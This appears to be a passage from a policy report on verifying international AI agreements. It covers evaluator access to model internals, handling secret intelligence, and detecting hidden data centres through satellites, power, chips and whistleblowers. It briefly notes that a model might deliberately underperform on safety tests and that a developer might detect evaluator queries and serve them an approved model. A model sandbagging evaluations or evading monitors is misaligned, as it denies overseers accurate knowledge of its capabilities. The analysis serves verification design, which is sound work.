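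Evaluators who can only ask a model questions can't run such experiments. Apollo wants evaluators to receive the model's raw reasoning text, its internal states, versions with weaker safety controls, and permission to train it further. If a company's own testers have a tool, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need one.

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to share access to their models. A model without its safety controls could help an attacker, and evaluators can sometimes work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo have had access to the reasoning text of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. The playbook also recommends that evaluation reports describe their methods in as much detail as security and confidentiality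 allow.

Apollo replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, though it leaves the technical details to later research. Apollo again has an interest in the outcome, but its experiments support the request. Most of the access it wants doesn't require giving evaluators a copy of the weights. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and return only the internal states or test results an evaluator requests. Letting evaluators train the model further is riskier, so the developer should allow it only on a separate copy and delete that copy afterwards. An international body would not need this access itself if it could read the full reports of evaluators who had it.

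### The accused party's right to reply

Confidentiality that protects a source may deny the accused a fair hearing. The International Criminal Court faced this problem in its first trial. Prosecutors had collected more than 200 documents about the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, mostly from the UN, and had promised to use them only to find other evidence. Some of the documents might have helped his defence, but the prosecutors could not show them to him or even to the judges. The judges halted the case in June 2008. They let it continue in November, after the sources agreed to let the judges see the documents, and convicted Lubanga in 2012.

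An AI body could easily make the same mistake if it accepted intelligence under strict originator control. Before accepting a report, it should get the supplier to agree that an independent person may read it if the case becomes serious, and that the accused will be told of anything important in the report that helps their case. Some agencies would then share less, but the body could accept their reports as tips as long as it never based a formal finding on them.

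One common compromise is an unclassified summary of the evidence. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 because a UN committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice cancelled the measure, partly because nobody had told him what the evidence was. The EU then gave him a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again. It accepted that governments may keep some evidence secret, but held that at least one reason must be specific and supported by evidence.

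A summary for an AI developer's government could include the place, the dates and the suspected activity, but omit the job name and how anyone learned of the activity. A statement such as "We suspect an undeclared training run at this site between March and May" is specific enough to answer with records, unlike "We have concerns about your AI programme".

British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and challenges it on the accused's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the accused without permission, so it is hard to rebut a claim that only the accused would recognise as false. A special advocate would be most useful for testing whether a source was reliable or whether two reports came from the same person.

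The best compromise is for the body to collect the evidence again itself, as the IAEA did with its uranium samples. An AI body could use its normal powers to request a suspected site's power readings and scheduler log. But the timing of the request might still reveal that someone had given the body information.

Random inspections make it harder for a state to infer from an inspection that somebody reported the site. Suppose a state believes there is a 5% chance that somebody has reported a particular site, and the body inspects every reported site. If the body inspects no others, the state knows from any inspection that there was a report. If the body also inspects 10% of the other sites at random, the state can be only 34% sure, because 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.34. If it inspects half of the other sites, this falls to about 10%. Random inspections must look the same as those prompted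 by reports, so inspectors should request the same broad set of records each time and search for the suspicious job afterwards.

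## What the combined sources can and cannot verify

An international body with good access to a developer's records could check a declared training run fairly well. The same records would reveal almost nothing about a secret data centre, because they cover only the computers the developer admits to having. To look for hidden activity, the body needs evidence from outside the company, much of which governments control. Such evidence includes satellite photographs, records of electricity use, customs and payments, and accounts from people willing to talk.

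### Data centres seen from above

Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from above if nobody tries to hide them. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of such sites, looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size doesn't need all three. The researchers count and measure the cooling fans to work out how much heat they can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has a capacity between 71 and 140 megawatts.

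Some power estimates are badly wrong. The researchers got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Photographs are particularly useful for checking what companies say about construction. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and a metal frame was nearing completion only in August, though the company may have meant something else by its announcement. In Memphis, photographs taken from an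 aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where the developer xAI had permits for 15. FAS considers satellite photographs less suitable for finding unknown sites or following what happens inside a finished one.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and many sites below 100 MW are missing. Even at a known site, outsiders may not know who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has as much computing power as 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

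Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how detection gets harder as sites shrink in *How to Catch a GPU*. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would look unusual. They cite a test in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. So small a test is weak evidence for a general limit, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

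Ten thousand H100s can still do a lot of training. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each cluster size and how long a cluster of that size would take, at 40% utilisation, to reach three limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, the EU's threshold is 10²⁵, and two other proposals would ban runs above 10²⁷.

| Hidden cluster | Power | What shows outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
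|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a container | 289 days | 8 years | Centuries |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100–150 MW | A large site with heavy power lines | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

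A cluster slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably could therefore reach the EU's threshold in about a month, but it would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. A high limit is much easier to verify but permits more capable models. Better algorithms worsen this tradeoff over time because developers can get the same abilities from less computing.

### Electricity, heat and hidden sites

Data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night, while offices use much less at night. An electricity company could search its records for this pattern, but it would also find smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 mining sites, some using up to 500 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data centre. This is practical because there are few smelters, but a 0.1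 MW cluster looks like any of several million medium-sized business customers. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in the electricity company's records.

Infrared images show heat from a large site, but nobody seems to have published how accurately they reveal the load at a data centre on land. More is known about the sea, where the Chinese company Highlander already runs small data centres. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s there. They calculated that even a 200 MW site would warm the surface by less than 0.3 °C in currents faster than about 0.17 metres a second, which are usual near the coast. Natural variation would mask such a small change. In a lake, the same site would warm the surface by roughly 0.7 to 2.4 °C.

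To detect a secret underwater data centre, microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of it, which usually means inside the suspected country's territorial waters. Even then, the hum of its transformers would sound much like a wind farm or a pumping station. But building the site would be hard to conceal because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Repairs would also be a problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, and technicians often fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put its secret data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

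Armed forces have experience with this kind of concealment. Aftergood (2008), in *China Takes Steps Against Imagery Reconnaissance*, reported on an American intelligence analysis of Chinese camouflage and deception against foreign satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

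### Following chips, money and people

Chips may be easier to track than data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres.

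Tracking works best for chips that factories have yet to make. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner, though knowing the owner doesn't establish where the chips are. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Many of these chips probably belong to universities and small companies.

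Customs records could fill part of this gap. A declaration lists the exporter, the goods, the quantity and the destination, so the body could compare one country's exports with another's imports. The comparison fails if a trader mislabels the chips or resells them after they clear customs, and it doesn't cover chips that never cross a border.

Payments may also reveal a hidden computing cluster. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or nearly $400 million for 10 MW. A private company could hardly spend that much without its bank and suppliers noticing, but a government could hide the cost in a defence budget or spread it over dozens of firms. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, and two include detecting illegal chip trade. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of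 how often either method would reveal a hidden cluster.

There are no good measurements of how effective human sources are either. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence "unclear". A document from an insider may be more useful than many satellite photographs, but no one can calculate the chance of receiving one.

### Six claims put to the test

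Governments would probably ask an international body to check the six claims in this table. The table assumes that the developer lets inspectors in and that states share at least some of what they know.

| Claim | Best combination of sources | What it would establish | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared training run stayed under a limit | Chip counts, sealed training logs, separate power meters, repeats of parts of the run | An upper bound on the computing done at inspected sites | Work at other sites |
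| The required safety tests were run | Tests in an enclave or watched by evaluators, full transcripts, interviews | The result of a particular test on a particular version | Whether the test was good, and whether the model deliberately did badly |
| The model in use is the model tested | Sealed hashes of the weights, attestation, repeats of randomly chosen answers | That the sampled answers came from the tested weights | Special versions for some customers or for internal use |
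| No large undeclared data centre exists | Chip tracking, satellite images, electricity and customs records, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections | That a very large site is unlikely | Small, disguised or scattered sites |
| No undisclosed internal or military use takes place | Accounting for chip time, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | That known sites did little unexplained work | Use on a few chips, and bases closed to inspectors |
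| No copy of the weights is elsewhere | Access logs, monitored network links, searches at exits, intelligence | That nobody took a copy by a monitored route | Earlier copies, and any route without monitoring |

Satellite photographs hardly help to verify that a training run stayed under a limit, because a large site could do far more computing than the limit allows. In 90 days, the Google site in Omaha could do about 60 runs the size of the EU's threshold. The international body has to rely on records and meters, and their margin of error determines what it can confirm. If inspectors can measure computing to within 10%, they can confirm that a run declared at 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations stayed under 10²⁵, but not one declared at 0.95 × 10²⁵. Developers that come near a limit should therefore have to accept closer checks. The rule also needs to cover further training of a finished model, for which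 the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

State sources are of little use for verifying that a company ran a safety test, except when an employee reports that the test was faked. An evaluator who watches the test, or an enclave that runs it, provides strong evidence that it took place. But a developer could test 20 versions of a model and report only the one that passed, so the body should compare the reported tests with the job scheduler's records to count the attempts.

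Deciding what a passed test means is much harder. The body might verify that a model scored below 20% on a set of questions about weapons, but not that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. Baker and colleagues consider it a separate, unsolved problem to write technical rules that achieve their political purpose.

To check which model a company is using, the body could also send its own requests from ordinary customer accounts. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise these requests by their content or internet address and answer them with the approved model. Regenerating a random sample of real customers' answers avoids this problem but raises privacy concerns, because it involves reading people's conversations. The body also has to check the model's instructions, tools and safety filters, because the same weights can behave differently when these change.

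Whether inspectors can rule out undeclared data centres depends heavily on how well they account for a state's existing chips when the agreement starts. If chip tracking works from then on, a state can build a secret cluster only from chips it already had. Inspectors would need to make a thorough initial inventory, compare it with purchase records, and finish before the state could move many chips. Hidden chips would become less useful as newer ones became faster, but better algorithms would partly make up for their age.

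**Internal and military use.** Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a military could use one on a few servers at an air base. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only thousands of chips running for months, and they acknowledge that smaller uses of advanced AI could be dangerous too. Research can require even fewer chips. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

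A job that a company labels "internal research" could be an experiment, or it could be agents doing the company's everyday work without the tests a public release would require. Interviews and transcripts would help distinguish the two.

The body could disprove a claim that no other copies of a model's weights exist by finding one, but it could never prove the claim. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Scher and Thiergart recommend using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that building closely. This would make new copies less likely but would not rule out earlier ones. A copy can do little on a large scale without chips, so the body might do better to look for undeclared data centres where someone could be running one on a large cluster.

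### Three schemes for combining the evidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine these sources. Baker and colleagues ask whether declared uses of chips happened as described, whether they followed the rules, whether known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether unknown clusters exist. They describe six "layers" of methods for answering these questions. Each layer relies on a different source: features inside the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, or national intelligence. Each is meant to help answer all four questions by itself, so that one can fail without ruining the result.

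The scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer to the four questions. Suppose the body has a 95% chance of detecting a false log but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A careful cheat would build a hidden data centre instead of falsifying a log, so the body's chance of catching the cheat would be about 30%, even if its chance of detecting a false log rose to 99%.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, looks for verification methods that would still work if four pessimistic assumptions were all true. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate that work despite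 its secrecy.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want to check | Rules on models, data and code | Five kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI | Where chips are, how large training runs are, whether test results are genuine |
| Small data centres | Outside the scheme | Included | Included, at least from about 5,000 chips |
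| Ready now | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Agreements to pool resources, and some to share knowledge or chips | Counting and guarding chips on site |
| Needs more work | Secure chips and monitoring devices | Checking what data centres compute | Most technical methods |

Harack and colleagues disagree most with Scher and Thiergart about how soon states could verify rules on computing in data centres. Harack and colleagues say states could not do this today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Both may be right, since Scher and Thiergart assume governments are willing to open their buildings, while Harack and colleagues want a system that protects military secrets. The two leading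 AI powers currently seem closer to wanting that protection than to opening their buildings.

They also differ on national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues count as a full layer. Harack and colleagues think that states can observe each other's data centres and power supplies from outside, but can't reliably find out what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues' view seems more realistic for routine checks, though an agency with a source inside a laboratory would sometimes know a great deal.

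The three studies agree that chips are the best thing to monitor, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people worked on more than one of them. Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher both helped write the Oxford report, and each also helped write one of the other two studies.

Work published in 2026 mostly identifies weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including all three of these studies, and found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as limits become stricter, but they don't conclude that researchers should put most of their effort there, since progress may be easier on the other problems. Scher extended the discussion from training to research and listed 28 possible measures, from searching code with AI to sting operations. Several, such as monitoring researchers'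 work devices, would be very intrusive, and he warns that some may prove undesirable.

### When the best-informed states have the most to hide

The United States and China have the leading AI developers and some of the best means of spying on AI projects. Most other members of an international body could not check what either government told them or notice what it left out. If neither reports a violation, there may have been none, or the only government that knew about it may have been protecting its own company.

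A government's silence about a developer is stronger evidence of compliance when that government would probably have reported a violation. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 5% chance that a developer is running a forbidden project, and ignore false accusations. If a rival government would report such a project 60% of the time, its silence lowers the probability to about 2%. If the developer's own government would report it only 5% of the time, its silence lowers the probability only to about 4.8%. An international body would therefore be wrong to give the two silences equal weight.

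Rivalry partly solves this problem, because American and Chinese agencies search for violations by the other country. But a government that discovers a rival's secret project may prefer to keep watching it, copy it or use the discovery in private negotiations rather than report it. The two governments might also silently tolerate each other's violations if both want to continue something the treaty forbids. Rivalry is weaker protection against violations by friendly countries, whose secrets neither power may want to expose.

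Whistleblowers can provide information even when their government chooses not to. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the money it collects as a result. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI body without the power to impose fines would need its members to fund the rewards, and whistleblowers would need a way to contact it without going through their own government.

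Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each of 500 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 99%. With 50 employees it would be 39%, and the organisers would try to choose people who wouldn't talk. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, which would leave fewer human witnesses.

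The body could also collect some evidence itself. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how photographs from Planet revealed missile silos that Beijing had not announced. Planet has more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all of Earth's land every day. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei site in China, so a private research group can examine Chinese data centres too.

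Buying satellite images would give the body independent evidence about large sites at a modest price. It should buy from companies in several countries, because governments can put pressure on suppliers. In March 2025, for example, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing. The body would still need states for intercepted messages and for police who can search a building. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, so that a government could not clear itself through its own investigation.

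These measures would reduce the body's dependence on the two powers but not end it. It could find a huge data centre without their help, but probably not a small military project inside either country.

### How to word the findings

Governments will use the body's findings to decide whether to keep their own promises, so they need to know how strong the evidence is. The IAEA already makes a distinction of this kind. For some states it concludes that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful use. For states that give it less access, it usually speaks only of "declared nuclear material". An AI body could use three terms:

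- **Verified:** The body checked the claim with evidence it can explain, and a violation of a stated size would very probably have come to light.
- **Consistent with the evidence:** The body found nothing that contradicts the claim, but a violation could have escaped it.
- **Unable to determine:** The body has too little evidence to say either way.

Any claim that something has been verified should specify the place, the period and the probability that the checks would have detected a violation. For example, a finding might read: "No training run above 10²⁵ operations took place at this site between March and May. Our checks would have detected one with 95% probability." Baker and colleagues accept that a checker will never be completely certain and mention 90% as a level that might be enough. States should agree on the required level before the first dispute.

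If a developer cooperated, the body could use the methods available in late 2026 to verify that evaluators had watched a required test. It could also verify that a training run stayed under a limit if the developer had too few chips to exceed it. For larger sites, it could usually conclude only that the developer's claim was consistent with the evidence. The same would be true of claims about which model was in use and whether there were undeclared data centres. The body normally could not determine whether a military was secretly using a model or whether a copy of the weights existed elsewhere.

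The body should give the reason whenever it can't determine something. Nobody is at fault if no method exists for determining it. But if a state refused access or a developer deleted its logs, the body should report that, because otherwise readers couldn't tell obstruction from a technical limit. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

An ambiguous sign, such as an unexplained rise in power use, should lead to further checks before the body chooses a term to describe it. Baker and colleagues suggest a request for clarification first, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks. If these fail, states could demand that the developer temporarily switch off the cluster, or impose limited penalties.

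The body should also avoid combining its findings into a single verdict that a country "complies". A developer might pass every check on training and testing while nobody knows whether its weights have been stolen. A government that reads only the overall verdict would miss this and might relax its defences against attacks that use a stolen model.
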